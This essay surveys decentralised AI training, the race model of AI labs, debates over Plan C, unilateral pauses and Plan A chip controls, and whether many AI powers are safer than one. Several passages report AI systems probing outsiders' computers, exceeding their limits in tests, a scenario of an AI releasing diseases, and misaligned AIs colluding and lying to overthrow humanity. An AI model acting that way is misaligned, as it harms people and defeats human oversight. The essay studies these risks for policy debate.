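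Decentralised training runs now communicate over the internet much more efficiently. Exchanging updates took about 18 percent of INTELLECT-1's training time but 5.5 percent for Covenant-72B, a model seven times larger, even though the Covenant-72B run exchanged updates more often.

### Could they catch up with the frontier?

The largest training runs over the internet that Epoch AI found in December 2025 used about a thousandth of the computation behind Grok 4, as did Covenant-72B. But the computation used in internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, so the gap has been narrowing by a factor of four each year. Epoch calculates that internet runs would catch up in 2031 if both trends continued. Many people at the leading companies forecast that transformative AI will arrive before then.

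The trend may not continue. Staying on it would require completing a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, more than 20 times the size of Covenant-72B. Epoch uses two earlier projects to estimate how much hardware a decentralised network could attract. Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training use computers differently, so the real figure would probably be lower. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment. Its machines can't train AI models, but the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to train a frontier model in 2025.

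Given the difference between those two figures, a network would probably have to pay its participants. Epoch thinks networks that run over the internet could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

Better methods won't close the gap by themselves, because large companies can use them too. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" only for training across many sites under one organisation, and note that OpenAI and Google already train this way across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a single run that would use 10 gigawatts of power across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Google's researchers are still improving DiLoCo, a technique that lets strangers train together over slow links, most recently in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and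 colleagues, 2026). The technique also helps Google train across its own data centres, which have much faster links.

### Unreliable machines and dishonest participants

If every computer must finish before the next round starts, each round takes as long as the slowest computer needs. A project can set a deadline and ignore late results, but then it loses some of the work. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) simulated this on a small model. With a loose deadline, 86 percent of the updates arrived in time and the model was almost as good as one trained on an ideal network, but training took nearly five times as long. With a tight deadline, only 22 percent arrived and the model was clearly worse. Avraham and colleagues found that their method could handle a tenfold difference in speed between computers, but learning suffered when fewer than about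 85 percent of them took part in averaging.

Data centres also have to deal with failures. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. The big companies also want software that handles failures better, so unreliable machines are likely to keep becoming less of a problem.

Dishonesty is a problem more specific to open projects. A participant might submit random numbers to collect a reward, copy someone else's work, or try to damage the model. The Covenant-72B run used a validator, which applied a sample of the updates and measured whether each one reduced the model's errors. The run also assigned each participant particular data to train on. If an update helped more on other data than on the assigned data, the validator lowered the participant's score, on the assumption that the participant hadn't done the assigned work. To stop one huge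 update from dominating the average, the system scaled each update relative to the median size.

These checks kept the run going with at least 70 participants in total and an average of 17 contributing at a time. They don't prove that the system would stop an attacker who submits useful updates while slowly teaching the model something harmful. Checking a sample can come to take less work, but a project open to strangers will always need some protection that a company training on its own machines does not.

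Hardware requirements also limit open participation. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which rules out almost all hobbyists. Pluralis accepts much cheaper machines, but has trained a much smaller model.

### Who makes the decisions?

Neither run was fully decentralised. Pluralis operated the service that admitted computers and assigned them to stages. Covenant AI's researchers chose the model's design and training data, and its participants exchanged updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Participants supplied the hardware, but a small team could still act quickly when it had to intervene. When fewer participants joined than planned, Covenant AI's researchers extended the training schedule, and when progress stalled near the end, they reduced the size of each update.

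Handing these choices to the participants would make the project more decentralised and probably slower. Many blockchain projects govern themselves through a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, in which people vote on proposals with tokens they own and software can carry out the result. *Slaying the Dragon*, by Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), describes low turnout and tokens concentrated among a few holders, which can leave a small group in control anyway. Public votes may therefore slow such a project without making it much more independent.

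Balietti and colleagues accept that central decisions are often better in a crisis, but point out that a hierarchy can become a bottleneck and fail to use what people outside it know. Decentralised groups can move quickly when members don't need each other's permission, as when hundreds of programmers adapt an open-weight model in different ways. This helps less with training one large model, because everyone has to agree on a single design, dataset and schedule.

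Faster research would make the delay from group decisions matter more. Suppose a project needs six months to develop a model and holds three votes, each lasting two weeks. The votes add about a quarter to the development time. If AI tools cut development to one month and the votes stay the same, the votes take longer than the development. Groups can shorten their votes or delegate technical choices, but many independent people can't share control without some time for discussion.

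### The gap in capital

By mid-2025, the most prominent start-ups in decentralised training had raised about $145 million between them, according to Kryś and colleagues. A year later, Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion, or about $180 million a day. Revenue isn't profit, and the start-ups may have raised more since, but with a gap this large, cheaper methods alone can't bring these groups to the frontier.

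The gap could narrow if investors became more interested or cheap chips more plentiful. A network might also obtain data that a large company can't buy. Kryś and colleagues suggest that people and firms might let a model learn from private records if the records never left their computers. But a project that gives its model to everyone will still struggle to charge for it, so it needs donors, a government, a token whose price holds up, or another business to pay for training.

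Pluralis hopes to solve this by ensuring that no one holds the complete model. Because each participant holds only one stage, the network could charge for access and share the income with the people who trained the model. Pluralis is also working on ways to stop anyone from assembling the full set of parameters. If that works, contributors would have a much better reason to invest in large training runs. But a group that objected to the network's rules couldn't copy the model and leave, as Ethereum's users could with its blockchain in 2016.

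## Should cautious developers race, stop alone or seek a common slowdown?

If open projects cannot train frontier models themselves, a few companies decide how much time everyone else has before transformative AI arrives. Some people at those companies say that superintelligence might kill everybody, yet they keep working towards it. In the last months of 2026, several writers who mostly agree about the danger disagreed over what a cautious developer should do. It could race to stay ahead of less careful rivals, stop on its own and hope that others follow, or press for an agreement that slows everyone down.

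### A race in which caution costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a small mathematical model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one counts. The model has these parts:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*. If *μ* is large, skill usually decides the race. If it is small, a mediocre team can win by cutting corners.
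- Each team chooses how many precautions to take, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, using the winner's *s*.
- A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

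Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes precautions of 0.5, its speed is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The second team can overtake it by choosing precautions just under 0.3, which gives it almost a 30 percent chance of a safe victory, worth nearly 0.3. If it stays behind, the leader avoids disaster half the time, which is worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the second team. So the second team chooses the lower precautions and overtakes. To prevent this, the leader must reduce its own precautions to 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster to 60 percent. In general, the most precaution the leader can take without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity, here 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

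Both teams would be better off if they agreed to take full precautions. The leader would still win, and the result would be worth 1 to it instead of 0.4, and 0.5 to the second team instead of 0.2. But the agreement wouldn't hold without enforcement, because the second team could secretly lower its precautions to 0.79, win, and get 0.79. If enmity is 1, the teams may not reach an agreement at all, because the second team gets nothing when the leader wins, however safely, and so has no reason to sign.

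Now suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its precautions by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth *es* to it. But its own victories become less safe by *d*, and with *n* teams it wins 1/*n* of the time. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*ne*)

or at full precautions if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the average chance of disaster for *μ* = 1, depending on what the teams know.

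| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. Teams that know nothing are the safest, which Armstrong and his co-authors found surprising. A leading team that knows it is barely ahead can't be very cautious without endangering its lead, and a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. Greater differences in skill reduce the risk. With *μ* = 4, two teams with an enmity of 1 take full precautions if they know nothing, but face a 23 percent risk if they know everything.

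The model assumes that all teams dislike disaster equally, that complete precautions always work, and that nobody can lengthen a lead. Writers in 2026 disagree about all three assumptions.

### Plan C

Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* defends a strategy he calls Plan C, which Buterin (2026) summarises in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Companies that are serious about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want, race to widen their lead over companies that aren't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the leading companies agree among themselves to pause. They use this lead to make one AI as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

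The race model supports part of this. If enmity is 0.5, a leader who is 0.5 ahead can take full precautions without tempting anyone to overtake. Plan C is an attempt to get a lead that large and then use it up on safety.

A lot depends on how long the lead would be. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) attributes a similar plan to Anthropic and expects the company to have less than a month of lead to use. The November scores of the three leading companies, which were within four points of each other, make that plausible. But if all three joined the pause, the relevant lead would be the one over the first company outside the group. Their lead over developers of open-weight models is about four to seven months. The plan therefore needs the fiercest competitors in the industry to trust each other when they would gain most from defecting.

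The plan also works only if a few months are enough. Alexander thinks a really good version of it would work more than 90 percent of the time. Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to *Against SURA* quotes an exchange in which Alexander explained the figure to Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, and he put the risk under a really good Plan C at a little less than half of that because it is much better than what he expects to happen. He therefore got the figure by adjusting his overall estimate, not by asking what researchers could finish in the time. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect a solution from one side working alone with a lead of six to twelve months.

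Zvi is less certain than either of them. He agrees with Alexander that success would mean stringing together enough stopgaps for AI systems to take over the alignment research. But he sees several places where this could fail nine times out of ten. The stopgaps may not be good enough. The companies may execute the plan badly, as he thinks their present conduct suggests. And people could solve alignment but still use the resulting AIs in ways that doom everyone.

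### Stop unilaterally, raise awareness

Alexander coined the term SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for a view he opposes. In his definition, which Zvi quotes, SURA holds that companies that take alignment seriously must stop whether or not they expect others to continue, that their employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that countries should restrict AI even if their rivals won't. He complains that the view comes "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

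He would most like a worldwide pause, but he doubts that it will happen. His main argument is that without one, a lot depends on whether the leading companies employ people who care about safety, and a campaign to make those people resign would leave the companies to people who don't.

Zvi calls this Alexander's strongest point and accepts that it is true for the world as a whole, but he denies that it settles what any one person should do. If every careful researcher left every leading company, Plan C would suffer. If a few leave and explain why, he expects that to help the prospects of a worldwide pause, and probably Plan C too, since public alarm also puts pressure on the companies that remain. He also rejects the argument that someone else would build dangerous AI anyway.

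Buterin himself used a similar argument in February, when he told Yakovenko that working on AGI meant doing what someone else would do two months later. If so, neither joining nor quitting a laboratory achieves much. Both choices matter more for people who would behave differently from their replacements. Alexander thinks careful researchers would, and Zvi thinks their public resignations would matter more than their influence inside.

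The effect of a company stopping is hard to predict because, in the race model, it depends on how close in capability the remaining companies are. Take three teams with capabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, an enmity of 0.5, and full knowledge of each other. The leader takes precautions of 0.4, so the risk is 60 percent. If it quits, the second team leads by only 0.1 and takes precautions of 0.2, so the risk rises to 80 percent. But if the third team's capability is 0.2, the second team leads by 0.4 after the leader quits and takes precautions of 0.8, so the risk falls to 20 percent. Alexander would add that the remaining companies may care less about disaster than the one that left. The model doesn't allow for this, and it would make quitting look worse.

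### If everyone reasoned that way

Buterin's essay of 28 November uses Alexander's earlier writing to argue against him. In the 2010s Alexander argued for what he called asymmetric weapons, methods such as honest debate that favour whoever is right, over methods such as violence that work equally well for anyone. Buterin takes from these essays a version of the Golden Rule, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C is the exact opposite of this.

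Buterin compares Alexander's plan with the views of an American technology entrepreneur who wants the United States to win and dominate. Alexander's version is much more thoughtful, but Buterin thinks the two plans are functionally almost identical. In both, the good side has to build the dangerous machine quickly so that the bad side doesn't build it first. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in all of this.

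According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin argues that if several laboratories each believe they are the careful one, Plan C would become a race among them, and each would start to treat faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat. The two-team example supports his argument. If both teams raise their capability by 0.2, from 0.8 and 0.6 to 1.0 and 0.8, the lead is still 0.2 and the chance of disaster is still 60 percent, but the AI arrives sooner, which leaves less time for everyone working on an eight-year project.

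The result of this kind of test depends on how one words the rule. "Whoever thinks they are the good side should race" gives terrible results if everyone follows it, while "Whoever really is more careful should stay ahead" gives good results if people can tell who that is. Buterin's argument relies on people usually being unable to tell, and on everybody in a conflict tending to be sincere. SURA easily passes the same test, since there would be no race if every company stopped, but Alexander is asking what to do when some companies don't stop.

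EconoTimes reports further doubts about the plan. The plan assumes that people can align a superintelligence, that they can work on its safety separately from its capabilities, and that the leader will keep control during a high-pressure race. It would leave decisions to a small circle of executives, officials and advisers. Buterin also complains that the companies' proposals for sharing the wealth focus on their own countries, leaving everyone else without an enforceable claim.

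Buterin recommends SURA as one option for employees who think the work is too dangerous, and also mentions moving to work entirely devoted to social benefit or leaving the field quietly. He has some sympathy for the developers of open-weight models in China and elsewhere because he thinks public weights could reduce the advantage of the closed laboratories and spread defensive tools, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). This conflicts directly with Plan C, because Buterin wants to shrink the lead that Alexander wants to use as time for safety work.

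### Alexander's answer

Alexander replied within a few days, and Pace (2026) reproduces part of his reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander says he favours bargains that benefit both sides. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. But he says he never suggested that people should press the better side to surrender if bargaining fails. He wants countries to avoid war, for example, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would also like a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, but doesn't think any country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

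Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens responds by arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In the other, a country builds enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, to seize power before a worse country does.

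The two sets of analogies differ in where the danger comes from. A Ukrainian victory doesn't put the whole world at risk, so it makes sense to want the better side to win. In the AI race, the winner may cause the catastrophe, even with good intentions. If a careful company's AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and a careless company's has a 60 percent chance, Alexander has a strong case for helping the careful one. If the chances are 50 and 60 percent, Pace is closer to the truth, because the careful company would be taking an enormous risk for a small improvement. Nobody can measure these probabilities yet. Alexander's nuclear analogy also partly weakens his case, since countries can hold nuclear weapons for decades without using them, while Plan C ends with someone releasing a superintelligence.

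### A pause with conditions

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of stopping alone. In a better version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes the work if no other company pauses in response.

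This answers Alexander's complaint that SURA has no plan for what to do if the race continues. The company would lose a few weeks or months of progress, but it would keep its people and customers. It could also define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much simpler than defining one that fits every company in two or three countries.

A company could instead promise to pause if others do, and give up nothing in the meantime. Irving doubts that this is easier to achieve than stopping first. The company would later have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really paused, and it would have a strong interest in deciding that they hadn't. He thinks companies rarely act on that sort of evidence. Stopping first removes the need for the promise, although the company still has to judge when it has waited long enough.

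The size of the lead also matters. A company six months ahead can pause for two months and still be in front. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead will be under a month, Anthropic would probably fall behind before a rival had decided how to respond.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after their systems attacked or probed outsiders' computers. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training by trial and error.

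| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models to prepare them for release | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External hacking tests and the riskier parts of reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it was confident of better safeguards |
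| Anthropic | The start of the main training of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and let it return once the company had promised more safeguards.

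The companies paused to make repairs and meant to resume afterwards. These pauses show that a leading company can stop training for weeks and survive, but they provide little evidence about whether it could stop for a year or whether a rival would follow. The effect on a slow project is tiny. If the median wait for transformative AI is three years and a six-week pause delays the whole industry by six weeks, an eight-year project's chance of finishing before it arrives rises from about 16 to 17 percent.

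Companies have also become less willing to bind themselves in advance. Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to stop if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable, but version 3, which took effect in February, dropped the unilateral commitment. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin includes this change in a list of criticisms, which Zvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* along with Amodei's response. Calvin also lists an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which summarises the reasoning behind Plan C. Amodei answered with his own list, which included delaying the Mythos model, and Zvi agrees that the items on it required substantial sacrifices.

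### Pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has asked for a slowdown that applies to everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he argued that AI progress should be slow enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and then seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, and OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluator, according to Zvi in *AI #197*. This is a small example of one company moving first and another following, as Irving hopes will happen, although letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run.

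The second part of the essay, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement, which includes a "speed limit on recursive self-improvement" so that people stay involved in building AI. In Hot Air's summary, companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not only before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training as well as release if it found the risk unacceptable.

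Hot Air is hostile to the proposal. It points out that Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and suspects that the auditors would come from a movement with close ties to the company. Self-interest doesn't make a proposal wrong, and a speed limit would bind Anthropic too. But limiting every company's speed tends to preserve their current order, so the suspicion is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic choose the auditors.

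An earlier draft gives stronger reason for doubt. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating. To halt the training of a model, the Commerce Secretary would have had to personally approve a detailed case, take it to a single federal court, prove an imminent risk, and show that no milder measure would work. An order would have lapsed after 45 days. Wiblin wasn't sure that a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction in the following year would have been enough to obtain one. Such an order might stop one reckless company for six weeks, but it couldn't hold an industry to a steady pace.

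Slowing down together also requires the companies to know how fast the others are moving. OpenAI has published a measure of how well its base models predict text over time, and Zvi reports that it suggested this could help with pacing. In the race model, this openness can raise or lower the risk. In the four cases worked out earlier for *μ* = 1, teams that know their own capability are as safe or safer once they also know everyone else's. But with *μ* = 4, two teams and an enmity of 1, the same knowledge raises the risk from 8 to 23 percent, because a leader that learns it is barely ahead can't be very cautious without losing its lead. Openness is clearly useful under an enforced agreement, which depends on noticing when someone speeds up.

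### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a common slowdown is Plan A, the course recommended in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Alexander helped write the scenario, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains it. Under Plan A, an American president offers China joint regulation of AI in the late 2020s, and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie.

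From then on, AI capabilities are capped, and both countries raise the cap at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at the level of the best human experts. For several years these AIs work on alignment and most of the world's other problems, while guarded data centres contain them and other AIs monitor them. Around 2040, if people are convinced the AIs are safe, they give them final control of things like nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy. Superintelligence comes only after that.

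Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not going even slower. Agreements between rivals break down. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Either country in a slowdown agreement could hide some chips and train a dangerous AI in secret, though the scenario's forecasters think this would take more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, the computing power needed for a dangerous AI may also shrink until a university could supply it, and then nobody could verify compliance.

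The first of these is the plan's weakest point. If a deal signed in 2029 has a 6 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has only about an even chance of lasting until 2040. America might also insist on terms that left China permanently behind, which China might refuse to sign. If they signed and the deal then failed, the race would resume with better chips, although the world would have had some extra years to prepare.

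Plan A postpones until about 2040 the moment when somebody might permanently settle who holds power, but a slow project would gain less time than that. In the scenario, AI can do most office work by the mid-2030s, and in some years the economy at least doubles. An eight-year project that starts now would finish just as its users' working lives were changing drastically. The delay therefore helps a project meant to influence the settlement much more than one that was counting on thirty ordinary years.

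### Registering and halting chips

The agreement would regulate specialised chips, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of them and only a few factories can make them. Astral Codex Ten and its later post on chip regulation describe a system in which these factories register with their governments, admit inspectors from both countries and sell only to licensed buyers, who need permission to resell. Inspectors trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The forecasters think this would find 98.5 percent of them. The chips then go to registered data centres, which must be secure against hackers, publish the size of their training runs and prove that they are running the programs they claim to run. Developing the technology for that proof would take another year or two.

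Eventually the chips would also carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Each chip could, for example, require a new digital signature from both governments every week. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If either government withholds its signature, the chip stops at the end of the week. It stops without being sent a command, so the owner can't keep it running by disconnecting it from the network.

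Buterin proposed something similar in his *d/acc* follow-up of January 2025, as a last resort if legal liability proved too weak. The chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies, and the same signatures would cover every chip in the world, so the bodies could stop all the chips or none. He thought this might cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He and Alexander therefore agree that someone should be able to stop the machines, but disagree about who should have that power and whether they could use it against some people and not others.

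### Would chip controls concentrate power?

Some critics of Plan A called its rules Orwellian. Alexander replies that they closely resemble the way America regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and each sale goes into a database. He admits that this is extremely annoying for doctors and patients and sometimes causes shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and the system hasn't led to a police state. Chips should be easier to regulate because fewer companies make them. He expects the rules to raise prices by perhaps a few percent, while the price of computing falls 30 percent a year anyway.

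Ordinary people would hardly notice the rules. A typical AI chip costs around $40,000, so phones and laptops fall outside them. Training one frontier model on consumer devices would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. If production of these devices roughly doubled, governments might cap sales or require makers to redesign the processors so they couldn't train AI.

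This is a good answer to the fear of surveillance, but a much weaker one to Buterin's fear that a few people will decide what everyone else may have. The agency that regulates Xanax doesn't decide which countries will be powerful, and no foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy. Under Plan A, two governments would set the limit for the whole world. Other countries would get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Most of humanity would depend on promises it can't enforce, which is close to what Buterin objects to. Unlike Plan C, Plan A lets America and China each stop the other, but this check protects only those two countries.

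Buterin has suggested a way to give more countries a veto. The parameters of a powerful model would be split across several jurisdictions, in what EconoTimes calls a "transparent sandbox", and no organisation would hold the full set. Pluralis already splits models between strangers' computers, so the basic idea works at a small scale. A country that disliked how the others were using the model could withdraw its piece. But each extra country could also stop the model for bad reasons, and sending data between distant sites would slow it down.

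Plan A would affect some decentralised projects much more than others. It wouldn't affect Ethereum, whose participants use ordinary computers, or Debian. But it could restrict projects that train models over the internet. Covenant AI's participants needed specialised AI chips, which Plan A would allow to run only in licensed data centres. Pluralis mostly used consumer graphics cards, which might be exempt until somebody used them to train a model large enough to worry regulators, so a project like this would be more likely to lose its exemption as it became more successful.

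Plan A would also ban large companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a genuine cost to freedom", but doubts that many companies would still give away a model that cost $10 billion to train. It mainly argues that nobody can add safeguards to a model once strangers have downloaded it. People could keep running the models they already had, and no one would search their computers for those models. By the mid-2030s, though, they would have to choose between a model about five years old that they controlled and a far better one that two governments could switch off.

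## Would a world of many AI powers be safer than a world of one?

Plan A would let two governments switch off every powerful AI in the world, because its designers fear what many independent owners might do. Ramez Naam is more worried about the two governments. In *Plural AI* (2026), he calls concentrated power the greatest risk and wants a multipolar outcome, with AI spread as widely as possible. His opponents reply that more owners mean more chances of disaster, and that competition could push people aside even if nobody intends it. Many contributors to slow, decentralised projects work on them to keep power spread out, and that reason holds only if Naam is at least roughly right.

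### Why many might be safer

Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States when he was three. His father did not learn how much the Egyptian government had lied to him until he could read uncensored books. Naam thinks AI is more like the printing press than nuclear weapons. He quotes Pope Alexander VI, who in 1501 thought full control of the presses was necessary because they could spread evils as well as useful books. The comparison explains Naam's instincts better than it supports his conclusion, because an AI, unlike a pamphlet, could design a virus.

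Naam's practical argument is that relying on one model creates a shared weakness. If hospitals, banks and armies all run on the same model, anybody who learns to fool it can attack all of them at once. If they use several unrelated models, most of the models keep working and can help find the fault. Naam would like developers to use their AIs to check one another's. He also thinks that customers can easily switch between models, so even a few competing closed companies are much safer than a monopoly, and that open-weight models add further protection.

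Having several powers also makes mistakes easier to see. By 1989 people could compare East Germany with West Germany and judge which economic system worked better. If the whole world had used one system, people couldn't have made that comparison, and their rulers could have blamed shortages on bad weather.

Naam would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Several of his opponents believe this, so the disagreement is partly about facts. But his condition leaves out a model that is dangerous only when someone uses it to help kill people.

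### Keeping the leader within reach

Many AI powers can check one another only if none of them gets too far ahead. Vitalik Buterin told the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that the worst case is a sudden leap, because whoever made it could quickly find all the other possible improvements before anyone else.

In *Balance of power*, a December 2025 essay, Buterin proposes spreading technology so that leaders cannot keep all of it. Governments already do this in some ways. The European Union makes phone companies use a common charging port, China has required foreign firms to share technology, and bans on non-compete clauses let employees take what they know to a rival. Buterin also wants people to build products that connect to a dominant company's service without its permission.

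A small calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a leader doubles its capability every year, while a follower working alone improves by half. If they start level, the leader is nearly 18 times as capable after ten years. If the follower can also close a quarter of the remaining gap each year by copying, it still never catches up, but the leader is never more than 1.75 times as capable. If copying closes only a tenth of the gap each year, the limit is 3.25 times.

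But a company has less reason to pay for discoveries that others can copy. Copying would also use up the lead that Plan C sets aside for safety work, and it spreads whatever is dangerous in the technology.

### What could the second-strongest AI do?

In the worse ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading AI releases engineered diseases in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin replied in July 2025 that the scenario gives the attacker almost godlike powers and leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are today. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, he argues, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings. He thinks an AI attack could still do terrible damage. But an AI that already has a strong position might not risk an attack that could fail.

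In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that a friendly rival could foil any particular weapon. But he expects that no such rival will exist by then, because the leader will have merged with its competitors or driven them out of business. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during an intelligence explosion and at least one had a trustworthy AI. But he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

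Tom Davidson, who wrote about AI-enabled coups, answered that a six-month lag seems fine because the physical infrastructure involved would take years to build. The balance-of-power case depends heavily on whether he is right. If he is, the present gaps between developers are small enough for followers to resist a leader, but if Kokotajlo is right, the gaps may already be too large.

Military force is harder to balance than technology. Kokotajlo points out that France could protect its power grid from superhuman hacking and still lose to an army of robots built in America and China. The defences Buterin proposes would make conquest harder, but somebody would also need forces that the leading AI did not control. Lukas Finnveden suggests that a government could buy the AI for different military units from different companies.

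Even that might fail if the AIs cooperate against people. Finnveden worries that several misaligned superintelligences could overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson thinks one of them might prefer to betray the others, because people can offer it contracts that courts will enforce, whereas the other AIs can offer only promises. Finnveden replies that people probably wouldn't offer enough, and that once AIs were capable enough, people couldn't tell which one was lying about the others. So rivalry between AIs protects people only while people can tell which accusations are true and reward the accuser enough.

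### How many failures does a disaster take?

Suppose each developer has a 20 percent chance of building an AI that tries to seize power. Whether five developers are safer than one depends on how many must fail to cause a disaster and whether they fail for the same reason. The last column assumes a 10 percent chance of a flaw common to all five, with separate flaws making up the rest of each developer's 20 percent.

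| Disaster happens if | Separate flaws only | Some flaws shared |
|---|---|---|
| The only developer fails | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of five fails | 67% | 50% |
| At least three of five fail | 6% | 11% |
| All five fail | 0.03% | 10% |

Naam's argument fits the bottom two rows, where the AIs that work restrain the ones that don't. His opponents think the second row is more realistic. The risk varies far more between these rows than it would with any plausible change in the number of developers.

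Shared flaws take away much of the benefit of having many developers. Abram Demski, commenting on Buterin's reply, notes that even hundreds of AI companies would train their models with similar methods and data. Distillation makes this worse because a model trained on another's answers can pick up its faults, so five companies that all distilled the same leading model would offer little more protection than one.

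### The vulnerable world

The best-known defence of the second row is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (good) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he thinks humanity has avoided one so far mainly by luck.

His main example is nuclear weapons. Making a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to get that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose instead that anyone could make one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would make the same discovery. Nobody could confiscate all the glass and metal. A few extortionists and nihilists would destroy cities, even if everyone else wanted peace.

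Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world with three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everybody opposes;
- there is no reliable way to solve global problems that touch on national security;
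- people's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

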